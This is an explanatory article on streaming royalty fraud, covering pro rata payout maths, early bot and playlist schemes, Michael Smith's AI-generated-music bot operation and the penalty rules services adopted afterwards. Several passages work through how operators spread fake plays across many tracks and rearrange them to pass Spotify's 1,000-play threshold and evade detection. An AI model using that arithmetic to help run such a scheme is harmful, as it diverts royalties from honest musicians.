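# Streaming royalty fraud and mass-generated AI music: the cases, the defences and the payout rules

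## How a play becomes a payment, and how it was exploited before AI

Streaming royalty fraud means faking plays of recorded music on services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer to collect the royalties those plays earn. Typically, someone who owns a set of recordings also controls a set of listener accounts, uses software to play the recordings around the clock, and collects money that would otherwise have gone to other musicians. The practice is about as old as streaming. It became much better known in September 2024, when US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with taking more than $10 million this way using hundreds of thousands of songs made by artificial intelligence (AI).

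Generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images or sound after training on existing examples, made songs very cheap to produce. It is separate from the fraud, because some AI-made songs have real listeners and software can also play songs that humans wrote and recorded. The fraud consists of artificial streams, which are plays that a service counts although no person chose to listen. Many come from bot accounts, which are streaming accounts run by software to generate plays. Artificial streams and bot accounts were both in use before AI could generate songs on demand, and both exploit the way services divide their money.

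### Where the money goes

A streaming service pools subscription fees with advertising income and keeps a share, rather than passing each subscriber's fee directly to the artists they play. Spotify says it pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue in royalties, with about four-fifths of that going to the owners of recordings and one-fifth to songwriters and their publishers. Out of a $10 subscription, a little over $5 pays for recordings and a little over $1 pays for songs. Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, according to Complete Music Update's *Spotify dubs itself the “the $11 billion+ growth engine”* (2026).

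The split exists because every track involves two rights, one in the recording and one in the underlying composition. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of Smith, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes both chains of payment. For the recording, the streaming service pays record companies and distributors, which then pay the performers. Distributors deliver artists' recordings to streaming services and pass the royalties back. ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* explains that artists without a label can use a distributor such as DistroKid or TuneCore for a small fee and keep most of what their music earns. Charlie Hellman, a Spotify vice president, told ABC News that after the company pays rights holders, “we sort of lose visibility of exactly what happens after that.”

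Songwriters get their money by another route. In the United States, services pay a percentage of revenue to performance rights organisations and to the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a non-profit that the US Copyright Office designated under a 2018 law. Performance rights organisations collect for the right to perform a song publicly, which includes streaming it. The MLC collects for the right to reproduce and distribute the song digitally. Each month the services send the MLC royalties and data on what people played, as The MLC's *How It Works* describes. The MLC then matches the plays to registered songs and pays the songwriters or their publishers.

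The US federal regulations in eCFR's *Royalty rates and calculations* set out how to calculate the MLC's share. In 2026 a service starts with either 15.3% of its revenue or an alternative figure linked mainly to what it pays for recordings, whichever is greater. It subtracts the performance royalties it owes, and the remainder (or, for some kinds of subscription, a minimum amount per subscriber) becomes the pool. The MLC divides the pool by the total number of plays and multiplies the result by each song's plays.

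eCFR's *Regulations of General Application* requires a play to last at least 30 seconds, or the full length of the track if it is shorter. Each play of a song longer than five minutes counts as 1.2 plays or more, but short tracks are not discounted, so a 35-second track earns as much per play as a four-minute one. The regulations also exclude any play that results from "User Manipulation", such as by click farms or bots. An artificial stream should therefore earn a songwriter nothing, but in practice it earns the same as any other play until somebody identifies it.

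### Dividing the pool

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services still use pro rata payment, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* noted in 2026. All the royalty money for a period goes into one pool, and each track receives a portion equal to its share of all plays. If R is the pool, S is the total number of plays and sᵢ is the number of plays of track i, then:

Track i receives R × sᵢ / S

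Spotify does this calculation every month in each country. *How is streamshare calculated?* (Spotify, 2023) gives the example of an artist with one in every 1,000 streams in Mexico, whose rights holder receives one dollar of every $1,000 in the Mexican pool. Spotify pays no fixed price for a play. The "per-stream rate" that musicians often quote is the total payout divided by the total plays, so it changes when either total changes.

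Suppose someone adds F fake plays and the service fails to notice. The total rises to S + F, while the pool stays the same. The fake plays earn R × F / (S + F), and each honest track receives R × sᵢ / (S + F) instead of R × sᵢ / S. Every honest track loses the same fraction of its income, F / (S + F).

If a service divides a pool of $9,000 among 1.8 million real plays, each play earns half a cent, and a band with 100,000 plays earns $500. If an operator then adds 200,000 fake plays, the total rises to two million and the operator collects a tenth of the pool, or $900. The rate falls to 0.45 cents, and the band earns $450. The service still pays out $9,000, so it loses nothing directly. The band would see only a slightly lower rate on its royalty statement, with no obvious reason for it.

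Real pools are far larger, which makes individual losses harder to see. Spotify says an artist with one in every million of its streams worldwide generated $10,000 on average in 2024. An operator who faked that share of plays would make about $10,000 a year, and an honest artist who earns $50,000 a year in royalties would lose about five cents.

### What one account can earn

The operator still has to pay for the accounts, at least if they are premium subscriptions. But a subscription has a fixed price and allows unlimited listening, and under pro rata payment the royalties grow with the number of plays. The Loop's *Who pays the price for click fraud in streaming music?* (2015) quotes a 2015 essay in which Sharky Laguana explained that, at $0.007 a play, 1,429 plays recover the price of a $10 subscription and everything after that is profit.

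Smith did a similar sum in October 2017. According to the indictment, he emailed himself an estimate that each of his accounts could play about 636 songs a day at an average royalty of half a cent. Here is what that rate implies for one $10 account over 30 days:

| Use of the account | Plays | Royalties |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 2,000 | $10 |
| Three-minute songs, played continuously | 14,400 | $72 |
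| Smith's estimate of 636 plays a day | 19,080 | $95 |
| 30-second plays, one after another | 86,400 | $432 |

At Smith's rate, the account pays for itself in a little over three days. These figures assume that the service counts every play, that half a cent covers all the royalties on a track, that the operator owns the rights and keeps all the money, and that one account's plays are too few to lower the rate. They leave out the distributor's fee, the computers and the cost of the music. However, the $10 subscription price is probably an overestimate, because Smith typically bought family plans, which US regulations define as covering up to six people and which cost less per user.

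The operator pays into the same pool as other subscribers, but profits by playing far more tracks than they do. If every subscriber pays $10 and the service passes on two-thirds, a rate of half a cent per play means the average subscriber plays about 1,333 tracks a month. At Smith's estimate, a fake account plays 14 times as many, so it draws out 14 times what its fee added to the pool. The fake accounts' fees offset only a little of the harm to others. In the example above, 200,000 fake plays would take 10 or 11 such accounts, whose fees would add about $70 to the pool. Legitimate tracks would still be more than $830 short.

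Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) define a formal test for this weakness in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*. They call a payment rule fraud-proof if nobody can add fake users and raise their own artists' income by more than those users' subscription fees. They prove that pro rata payment fails this test and that user-centric payment passes it. User-centric payment divides each subscriber's money only among the tracks that subscriber played, so a fake account can never return more than its own fee.

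Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, defends pro rata payment even on fraud. In the paper's model, artists can buy fake users, each producing as many plays as it can without being detected. Let β be the share of revenue that goes to artists and δ the cost of one fake user, measured in subscription fees. For an artist with almost no real audience, buying fake users pays only if each one's undetected plays exceed the average user's by more than the fraction ξ = (δ − β) / β. With β at two-thirds and δ barely above one fee, ξ is about one half, so the threshold is 1.5 times average listening. This is the same break-even as before, since 1.5 times 1,333 is 2,000. If detection keeps fake users below the threshold, no artist gains by cheating, whatever the others do.

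Yu also shows that fraud is self-limiting even when detection is weak. Each fake play lowers the value of all plays, including the cheater's own, until adding another fake user costs more than it earns. Total plays, real and fake, cannot exceed V times the real ones, where V is the fake user's excess over average listening divided by ξ.

The result is correct within the model, but the limit is too high to protect a service. An account running at Smith's estimate has about 13 times the average, which makes V about 26. Fake plays could therefore outnumber real ones by roughly 25 to one before the limit took effect. A service would have collapsed long before that, so the protection has to come from detection. Yu also argues that fraud can make payouts fairer, in the sense that the lowest-paid artist ends up with more. But in the model the lowest-paid artists are the ones who cheat, and a small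 band that refuses to buy plays loses income along with everyone else.

### Who buys plays, and how they get them

Some people pay for fake plays for reasons other than royalties. CNM (2023), the French state's music centre, matched the likely motives to different kinds of artist. Artists with large audiences may want to hold a chart position or reach a target in the first week after a release. Emerging artists may want to look popular, since a high play count can improve their standing in recommendation systems, get them onto playlists and help them negotiate better contracts. Some music projects exist only to generate income, and loop songs of 35 or 45 seconds through hacked accounts. A few buyers may want to get a competitor's music removed from the charts or from the service.

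Buying fake plays can make sense for a struggling musician even if the royalties never cover the price. The Fader's *What's the real problem with fake streams?* (2021) discusses research by Eric Drott, a music theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, on the many websites that sell plays. A place on one popular playlist can change the course of a career, and the article questions how much to blame artists who work under those conditions. Fake plays on a song are therefore weak evidence that its owner is running a royalty scheme. Under Spotify's current policy, artificial streams that it detects earn no royalties, do not count toward charts or public play counts, and do not improve a song's recommendations.

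The methods also vary, as do their costs. Bots are the cheapest to scale, since one computer can run many accounts at once. Click farms instead use workers who play tracks by hand. Ghosh and colleagues also consider operators who pay real subscribers to change what they play, which they treat as a form of bribery. They associate this with streaming farms and show that pro rata payment is vulnerable to it as well. Bribing subscribers could become more attractive if services made fake accounts harder to open.

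Fraudsters who hijack accounts avoid the subscription cost, because the real owner pays it. In January 2019, unknown bands appeared in the playlists of Spotify users who did not remember them. Reisinger (2019) reported that Spotify had not suffered a data breach and that intruders might have logged in by guessing weak passwords, though this was unconfirmed. Paid playlists are a less clear case, because artists who pay for help getting songs onto them may believe that the new listeners are real. Jenkins (2018), in *The Murky Business of Spotify ‘Playlist Pitching’*, examined services that sell this help.

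### Two schemes before AI

The best-known early case involved real listeners, and the band did not deceive them. In March 2014 the American funk band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of ten silent tracks, each 30 seconds long, and asked fans to play it on repeat while they slept. Michigan Public (2014) reported that Jack Stratton, the band's keyboardist and drummer, told fans that Spotify paid half a cent per play and that one night would bring in $4. Earning $4 at that rate takes 800 plays, or just under seven hours. In return the band promised free concerts in the cities that played the album most.

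It worked for seven weeks. Spotify called the album a "clever stunt", asked the band to withdraw it, and then took it down. Louder put the band's income at $19,655.56 from more than 5.5 million plays, plus a copyright payment of about $1,100. The rate per play was therefore closer to a third of a cent than to Stratton's figure of half a cent. Whether these streams were artificial is debatable, because a person chose to press play each night but nobody was listening. The money still came out of the pool that paid every other musician on the service.

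The second case looks much more like the later bot schemes, although most of what is known about it is inferred. In February 2018 Music Business Worldwide, a trade publication, reported on two Spotify playlists whose tracks traced back to an operation in Bulgaria. One of them, “Soulful Music”, had reached number 35 in Spotify's confidential worldwide ranking of playlists in September 2017, and number 11 in the United States, ahead of every playlist owned by a major label. It had fewer than 1,800 followers. Its 467 tracks were by artists with hardly any presence online, most of the tracks were barely longer than 30 seconds, and each had only about 1,200 listeners a month.

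Music Business Worldwide concluded that the listeners were probably 1,200 paid accounts controlled by one person or group. At $9.99 each, the accounts would have cost about $12,000 a month. The tracks averaged 43 seconds, so an account playing nonstop could reach about 60,000 plays in 30 days. All 1,200 accounts could reach 72 million plays, worth $288,000 at $0.004 a play. Skipping each track at the 30-second mark would have raised the total to 103 million plays and about $415,000. (Quartz's retelling attached the higher sum to the lower number of plays.) These estimates assume that the accounts ran without a break and that Spotify paid for every play. Spotify never confirmed the scheme, and nobody has published a record of the payments.

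The publication also said that the operator had probably broken no law, since all the accounts were paid for, but federal prosecutors charged Smith with wire fraud for similar conduct. The paid accounts do help to explain why the playlists may have lasted about four months. Spotify was receiving subscription income from what looked like loyal customers, and the losses fell on labels and artists.

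The playlists were so successful that an executive at a major label noticed them in the weekly ranking. The label eventually alerted Spotify, which deleted most of the tracks in October 2017. If the estimate of 72 million plays is right, each track averaged about 154,000 plays a month, and each supposed listener played every one of the 467 songs about four times a day. Vulfpeck, which advertised what it was doing, had averaged half a million plays on each of its ten silent tracks. McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, says the older bot schemes generally had the same weakness, because unknown songs by unknown artists are easy to spot when they suddenly gain millions of plays.

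An operator can make fraud harder to detect by spreading the plays out. Ghosh and colleagues note that a check on individual artists fails once fake users divide their listening among several. They also prove that finding the most suspicious group of artists under pro rata payment is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case efficiently as the catalogue grows. This is a worst-case result, and cruder checks may still catch many real schemes. But every extra artist needs identification and banking details, and above all the operator needs more music. The Bulgarian operator seems to have bought library recordings. Holding 72 million monthly plays to 1,000 per track would have taken 72,000 tracks instead of 467, and in 2017 somebody would have had to record or buy nearly all of them.

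## 2017 to 2024: how Michael Smith's scheme worked

Michael Smith also ran short of songs, until an AI music company began supplying him with thousands a week. Most of the public evidence about his scheme comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, which reproduces many of his emails. An indictment gives only the prosecution's account, and the case never went to trial. However, the department's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) confirms that Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, so the outline of the scheme is not in serious doubt, though some of the numbers are less certain.

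### Accounts, plays and royalties

Smith used what CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* calls "the classic streaming fraud ruse". He opened thousands of accounts on services including Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music, mostly under invented names. Creating the accounts took so much typing that he paid people in the United States and abroad to help. In May 2017 he told one of them to "Make up names and addresses".

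Smith paid for family plans on streaming services with debit cards in the names of made-up employees. The accounts ran on rented virtual computers, where software played his songs continuously. He also hid that he was operating all the accounts from his home.

Because he owned the songs outright, he could collect the royalties for both the recordings and the compositions.

Prosecutors charged Smith with wire fraud even though he had paid for the accounts. They based the charges on his false statements, such as the fake identities and his promises to obey terms of service that banned bots. They also argued that he deceived the services by making software look like real listeners.

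In the October 2017 email where he estimated each account's output, Smith also worked out totals for the whole system. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 bot accounts:

1,040 bot accounts × 636 plays a day = 661,440 plays a day

661,440 plays × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year

An account playing 636 songs a day without stopping could spend an average of two minutes and 16 seconds on each. Even at the full $10 per account, the subscriptions would have cost $10,400 a month, about a tenth of the $99,216 in monthly royalties Smith expected.

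The email describes what the accounts could produce, so it is weak evidence of what Smith earned in 2017. To collect that much, he needed to spread 661,440 plays a day over enough songs that the services would not become suspicious.

### Why songs were the bottleneck

Smith, a musician, had a small catalogue of his own, and using all his accounts to stream it would have made him as conspicuous as the Bulgarian operator. He described the problem in a May 2019 email: "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

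This limited his income, however many accounts he had. Suppose, for illustration, that services would tolerate 1,000 plays a month on a song by an unknown artist. Smith's 1,040 accounts could generate about 19.8 million plays in 30 days, so he would have needed almost 20,000 songs to use them fully. With 200 songs, he could safely have generated only 200,000 plays, worth $1,000 at his rate. About ten accounts could have done that, so the other 1,030 would have been a waste of money.

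In October 2018 Smith told two co-conspirators that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". That December he wrote that they needed songs quickly to get around the "anti fraud policies these guys are all using now". The services' checks evidently had some effect, because they forced him to find far more music for the same number of plays.

His first solution was to run fake plays on the catalogue of a music publicist, who became one of his co-conspirators. Later he tried to sell fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of the resulting royalties.

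According to the indictment, neither approach gave him enough songs. Each customer who bought plays would have brought only a limited number of songs. Musicians who buy plays also generally want a high count on a particular song, while Smith needed a low count on each of a huge number of songs. He would also have had to share the royalties or rely on what musicians were willing to pay, and every new customer would have been another person who knew about the fraud.

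### The AI supply deal

In about 2018 Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter. Prosecutors describe both as co-conspirators but have not named them. Their legal status was undisclosed as of March 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*.

They started with a test. By October 18, 2018, Smith had generated hundreds of thousands of plays of AI-made songs, and the promoter replied, "we've proved the model works." By Smith's earlier estimate, his accounts could generate that many plays in about a day. The test could show that services would accept the songs and count the plays, but it was too small to show how long they would keep doing so.

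Smith and the chief executive signed a contract on February 1, 2019. The company would supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, and Smith would own all the rights. He would add the song titles and artist names. In return, he would pay the company the greater of $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue from the AI songs.

At the minimum fee, each song cost Smith between 20 cents and $2, depending on how many the company delivered. He could recover that with 40 to 400 plays at half a cent each. The company's percentage exceeded the minimum once monthly revenue passed about $13,300, so the fee rose only when Smith was earning more. These terms let him risk little money upfront and gave the supplier a financial interest in the number of plays.

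At the top rate of 10,000 songs a month, Smith would have needed a little over seven months to acquire the 72,000 tracks that the Bulgarian operator lacked. Soon after the test, the supplier was delivering thousands of songs a week, and it eventually provided hundreds of thousands.

On June 5, 2019, Smith reported that the scheme had reached 88 million plays and was earning about $110,000 a month. He said the chief executive and the promoter were each receiving 10% of the proceeds, or about $11,000 a month. This does not match the contract, under which the AI company's share would have been $16,500 a month if all the revenue came from its songs. The three may have changed the terms, or some of the income may have come from other music. Smith also asked for another 10,000 songs so he could "spread this out more".

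The $110,000 is only slightly above the monthly income Smith projected in October 2017, a year before he began faking plays of AI songs. He already had the accounts and software by then. The AI songs seem to have let him use that capacity and later expand well beyond it.

The music did not have to be good, since nobody was supposed to listen to it. In March 2019 the chief executive told Smith that "this is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'". The audio files arrived with random strings of letters and numbers as names, and Smith replaced these with randomly generated titles and artists. The titles included "Zygotic Washstands" and "Zyme Bedewing", and the supposed artists included "Calm Baseball" and "Camel Edible". Any one of these names could pass for an obscure electronic act, though they look absurd in a list.

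Prosecutors argued that better AI made the scheme harder to detect. Their evidence is an August 2020 email in which the chief executive said that song quality was "10x-20x better now" and that the system could generate vocals. The argument is plausible, because a track that sounds like ordinary music is less likely to attract attention if an employee plays it. But the quoted passage does not mention detection, and bots play songs regardless of quality.

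The technology was also fairly basic. Its supplier had announced vocals as a new feature in 2020. When a judge sentenced Smith in October 2026, the US attorney said in the US Department of Justice's announcement that Smith had "exploited super intelligence technology", which is a strange description of such a system. The scheme needed cheap songs in bulk, which software could produce years before it could write songs that many people wanted to hear.

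### What spreading the plays achieved

The indictment's example of why Smith needed so many songs understates the plays per song by a factor of thousands. It says a billion plays of one song would raise suspicions, but if Smith spread them across tens of thousands of songs, "each song would only be streamed a couple of times." A billion plays spread over 10,000 songs is 100,000 each, and over 90,000 songs it is still about 11,000 each. Smith would have needed 500 million songs to average two plays each.

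The example makes more sense as a daily rate. Here is how Smith's estimated 661,440 plays a day would look with catalogues of different sizes, next to the totals for a billion plays:

| Songs | Plays per song each day | Plays per song from a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,614 | 10,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 661 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 2 | 3,333 |

With around 300,000 songs, each would receive a couple of plays a day. Smith's actual volume was higher. In February 2024 he boasted that his music had generated more than four billion plays since 2019, or roughly 65 million a month. If he had 200,000 songs throughout, each would have averaged about 325 plays a month, or 11 a day. The catalogue was smaller at the start, so the same number of plays would have meant a higher average per song. Even so, a song with a few hundred plays a month does not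 look like a sudden hit.

Spreading the plays also protected Smith's income when a service removed songs. Using his own figure of $12 million, and again assuming 200,000 songs, each song would have earned about $60 on average. Losing a thousand songs would have cost him at most about $60,000 in future income, even if they had just started earning. His supplier could replace them within a month, while an album that a conventional artist loses may have taken years to make.

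The randomly generated artist names also made checks on individual artists less useful, but Smith could not hide everything by adding songs. An account that played 636 songs a day was still playing far more than a typical subscriber. The royalties also had to reach Smith, so an organisation that could connect the songs to their owner would see that one man had an enormous catalogue, which looked stranger as he added songs to keep each play count low.

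### Reconciling the figures

The indictment says that Smith had "over a thousand" accounts in use simultaneously at the height of the fraud, and elsewhere that he had as many as 10,000 active accounts at certain points. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, used the larger figure, as did Tom's Hardware in *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*.

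Both figures can be true, because an active account is not necessarily playing music at a given moment and "over a thousand" sets no upper limit. The lower figure is also close to the 1,040 accounts in Smith's email from October 2017, early in the scheme. Music Business Worldwide gave that email's estimate of 661,440 daily plays as the operation's "peak", but later evidence suggests the peak was much higher.

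Smith's spending suggests that he had expanded the scheme by the early 2020s. Between about 2020 and 2023, he used $1.3 million of the royalties to fund the debit cards that paid for bot accounts. If he spent it evenly over four years, that was about $27,000 a month, enough for 2,700 accounts at $10 each, or considerably more on family plans.

The clearest evidence is from April 2023. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million fake plays in one month of that year, and Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026) adds that they were all on YouTube Music. That is about 2.7 million plays a day, four times the 2017 estimate for all services combined. At 636 plays per account per day, it would have taken about 4,240 accounts. Fewer than a thousand would have been enough if every play had lasted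 only 30 seconds, but a number in the thousands fits Smith's spending better.

Stereogum adds that Smith's total was roughly nine times that of Taylor Swift's entire catalogue on the same platform that month. That would give Swift only about nine million plays, which seems low for one of the world's most popular musicians. Tom's Hardware describes Smith's 80.9 million as plays by family accounts, so the comparison may cover only that kind of subscription. The 80.9 million figure is safer to rely on than the comparison.

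There are also three figures for the money:

- $12 million is Smith's own number, from the February 2024 email in which he boasted about his results since 2019.
- "More than $10 million" is what prosecutors alleged when they charged him in September 2024.
- $8,091,843.64 is the amount the court ordered him to forfeit.

The periods covered do not explain why the sums differ. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, attributes the $8 million to the whole period from 2017 to 2024, so the smallest sum covers more years than the largest. Smith may have exaggerated, or counted royalties that services credited to him but never paid. He may also have included music that real people played.

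The drop from $10 million to $8 million is harder to explain. The lower figure may leave out the shares of Smith's partners. If the chief executive and the promoter each kept taking 10%, Smith's 80% of $10.1 million would almost exactly match the amount he forfeited. But this could easily be a coincidence, and after the plea prosecutors used "more than $8 million" for everything Smith had fraudulently collected. The forfeiture is the best figure for the proceeds because Smith agreed to it and a court ordered it, while the other figures come from a boast and an allegation.

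Smith's estimate of half a cent per play was also too high, at least for the later years. Four billion plays at that rate would have earned $20 million. His claim of $12 million implies 0.3 cents per play, and the forfeited sum implies about 0.2 cents if the count of four billion is right. Some services may have paid less than he expected, and some may have refused to pay for plays they had identified as fake.

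### The warnings

Companies in the royalty chain noticed signs of the fraud several times, starting in the scheme's second year. On March 6, 2018, a Manhattan distributor told Smith that one of his songs "fit the criteria that is usually linked to store end streaming abuse". Smith asked the company to release the song anyway and assured it, "We have no intentions of committing streaming fraud."

The warning concerned only one song, and a suspicious pattern of plays does not prove who caused it. The distributor could have dropped Smith then, but it would have risked punishing an innocent customer. He was still using the company seven months later.

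In October 2018 the same distributor had much stronger evidence, as several services had reported abuse. The distributor told Smith that it planned to remove his releases from all of them. Smith called the accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy" and asked how to appeal. Prosecutors did not say whether the distributor went ahead with the removal.

Even if it did, the distributor could only take down music it had delivered. Smith could use other distributors, and by March 2019 he was working with at least one. He also began faking plays of AI songs in October 2018, and would soon have a supply of music that made losing his older releases much less important.

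The next warning came in March 2019, when a streaming service told another of Smith's distributors that it believed he had engaged in streaming fraud. Smith told the distributor that he had done "NOTHING to artificially inflate the streams on my two albums". He then wrote to the service, demanding proof and complaining that it had withheld his money. He suggested that any problem lay with promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate".

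This warning probably stopped some payments, since Smith was asking the service to reinstate his music and release the money. But it affected one service, and his complaint to the distributor was about two albums. The new contract already entitled him to at least 1,000 songs a month, and other services could keep paying him for them. Less than three months later, he reported earning $110,000 a month.

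Smith's denials helped him because each company had only part of the evidence. A streaming service could examine how accounts behaved on its own platform, but not on a competitor's. A distributor received reports from several services, but it did not control the listener accounts and knew only about the releases it handled. Smith could give each company an innocent explanation and then move his plays elsewhere. Cooke reports that Smith admitted at his sentencing, "I broke the law, I lied, I cut corners".

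According to the indictment, Smith falsely assured a Florida-based distributor on March 3, 2023, that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming. He had first given the Manhattan company such an assurance almost exactly five years earlier.

The MLC was better placed to see the whole catalogue because its data came from many services. In March and April 2023 it halted Smith's royalties and confronted him. Smith had used many songs to keep the play count of each one low, but Music Business Worldwide reports that the MLC had questioned how he could produce so much music so quickly.

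Smith's representatives denied that he had manipulated the plays or used AI. They told the MLC that none of his works were computer-generated and that "Mike is the 'human' author!" They also said that he used the same promoters as the major labels. Using AI was not the fraud, but if Smith had admitted to it, he could no longer have explained the size of the catalogue by saying he was a very productive composer.

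This time the denials did not persuade the MLC to resume payment, as far as the public evidence shows. After Smith's guilty plea, the MLC said that it had "identified the fraud early" and had prevented the diversion of mechanical royalties. It acted about 18 months before the criminal charges, but the scheme was already about six years old when it did so.

The halt also covered only a small part of the money. At Spotify's usual split, about four-fifths of Smith's royalties would have come from the recordings, and the MLC had no control over that share. The bots also kept running. They produced the 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music in April 2023, while Smith's representatives were still insisting to the MLC that he had done nothing wrong.

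## 2023 to 2026: how payout rules changed

Smith's bots were still making money in April 2023 because four numbers were in his favour: what each play earned, how many plays a track could take without attracting attention, what each track cost, and how likely he was to lose the money. The profit from a scheme like his is roughly:

Profit = tracks × (plays per track × revenue per play − cost per track) − cost of accounts − expected losses

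AI had already cut the cost per track to a dollar or two at most. From late 2022, the large streaming services changed their payment rules, mostly in ways that make fraud less profitable. Some of the changes also take money from musicians who never bought plays, and independent labels have objected strongly.

### Spotify's 1,000-play threshold

In November 2023 Spotify announced that a track would need at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. The rule has applied since April 2024. According to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, a track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which the company keeps secret so that nobody can aim for it. *Änderungen der Spotify-Richtlinien zum 1. Januar 2024* (2024), a position paper from VUT, the German association of independent music companies, gives the number as 50. Songwriters' royalties have no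 such threshold.

When a track qualifies, Spotify does not pay for its plays from earlier months. VUT gives the example of a track released in January that gets 250 plays a month. It reaches 1,000 plays in April and earns royalties on April's 250, but the first 750 earn nothing. A track that reaches 1,000 plays in its first month earns royalties on all of them.

Fraud was one of Spotify's reasons for the change. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify confirms details of how its royalty model will change in 2024* (2023) quotes the company as saying that uploaders would no longer be able to "generate pennies from an extremely high volume of tracks", which is a fair description of what Smith was doing.

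The effect depends on how thinly an operator spreads the plays. Take someone with Smith's four billion plays who divides them evenly among 400,000 tracks, four services and five years:

4,000,000,000 ÷ (400,000 × 4 × 5) = 500 plays per track, per service, per year

If all four services had Spotify's threshold, none of these tracks would earn recording royalties. Without the threshold, the four billion plays would be worth $12 million at 0.3 cents each, including about $9.6 million for the recordings.

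But the operator can easily rearrange the plays:

| Arrangement | Plays per track each year on each service used | Recording royalties |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 tracks, all played on four services | 500 | None |
| 400,000 tracks, each played on only two services | 1,000 | Paid |
| 200,000 tracks, all played on four services | 1,000 | Paid |
| 40,000 tracks, all played on four services | 5,000 | Paid |

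To meet the minimum number of plays per track, the operator has to use fewer tracks or put each track on fewer services, which makes the tracks slightly more visible. However, 1,000 plays a year is fewer than three a day, which would hardly make an unknown song stand out. Someone who controls a thousand accounts can also easily meet the minimum of 50 listeners.

The timing rule also favours bot operators over new bands, which can't choose when their listeners arrive. Software can give a new track 1,000 plays in its first month and then slow down, so that every play counts.

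VUT argues that the threshold makes fraud more attractive, because fraudsters whose tracks pass it now share the money withheld from tracks below it. This is true, but the effect is tiny. Spotify says tracks under 1,000 plays account for about 0.5% of all plays, so a fraudster who previously collected $1,000 would now collect about $1,005.

### Penalties for fake plays

A streaming service that detects fake plays can refuse to pay for them. The fraudster then loses the cost of generating those plays but keeps the royalties from any the service missed. Apple Music and Spotify have also added financial penalties for fake plays they detect, though their penalties work differently.

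Apple Music was the first service to act. In October 2022 it promised action against companies that repeatedly delivered music with significant stream manipulation, according to MacTech's *Apple Music began making financial adjustments for repeat fraudsters* (2023). Apple said only 0.3% of plays were manipulated, but it found manipulation on more than 85,000 albums from hundreds of labels.

9to5Mac's *Apple Music doubles the penalty for fraudulent streaming* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Apple raised its penalty from between 5% and 25% of the value of the fraud to between 10% and 50%. Apple also refuses to pay for the fake plays, so someone whose detected fraud was worth $1 million would lose that million and could owe up to $500,000 more.

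This changes the expected loss. If Apple catches a share q of an operator's fake plays and charges a penalty rate f, the operator keeps this share of what the plays would have earned:

1 − q − fq

At the maximum penalty rate of 50%, a fraudster whose accounts and songs were free would break even if Apple caught two-thirds of the plays. Under the old maximum, Apple would have had to catch four-fifths, and with no penalty, all of them. An account that costs $10 and generates $95, as Smith estimated, would stop being profitable at a detection rate of about 60%, compared with 89% with no penalty.

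The calculation assumes that the operator ends up paying the penalty. Apple deducts it from the royalties it owes, which normally go to a label or distributor. Apple's *Reporting and tools to prevent stream manipulation* describes this deduction, which is listed as a "Stream Manipulation Adjustment". If the customer behind the fraud has withdrawn the money and disappeared, the distributor may have to absorb the loss.

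Spotify instead charges a flat fee for each track. The charge began in April 2024 at €10 per track per month, and TuneCore told its customers that it would pass the cost on to them. Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* says that it bills labels and distributors for "flagrant artificial streaming" only when the rate is very high, but does not define "very high". In *Spotify and the penalties for Artificial Streaming*, the small distributor Sepulchral Silence puts the cutoff at 90% of a track's plays and adds that the track must come down.

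A flat fee raises the cost per track, the cost that generative AI had reduced most. Smith paid at most $2 per song at his contract's minimum fee, so one flat fee would be at least five times the price of the song.

The two penalties hurt different kinds of fraud. Here is what each service would charge if it caught every fake play on a track in one month, assuming for comparison that both pay 0.3 cents a play:

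| Fake plays on the track | Royalties withheld | Spotify's charge | Apple's maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3 | About $11 | $1.50 |
| 10,000 | $30 | About $11 | $15 |
| 1,000,000 | $3,000 | About $11 | $1,500 |

Spotify's per-track charge is trivial to someone buying a million plays for a chart position, but it could ruin an operator with a huge catalogue. If Spotify flagged 200,000 tracks in one month, the bill would be €2 million. Apple's penalty grows with the amount of fraud, so spreading the plays over more tracks does not change it.

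Spotify's threshold and its charge both push an operator towards fewer tracks with more plays on each, which is the pattern that exposed the Bulgarian playlists. But Spotify can only count the fake plays it detects. If the 90% cutoff is right and Spotify detects 85% of the plays on a track whose plays are all fake, the operator avoids the charge and still gets paid for the other 15%.

Apple says the penalties work. By 2023 it claimed that manipulation had fallen by 30%. *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion "fraudulent" music streams last year* (Ross, 2026) reports that Apple refused to pay for two billion plays, worth about $17 million, in 2025. Apple's *Stay one step ahead of stream manipulation* puts the current rate of manipulation at "well below 1%". All of these figures depend on what Apple detected, so a fall could mean that fraudsters gave up or that they got better at hiding.

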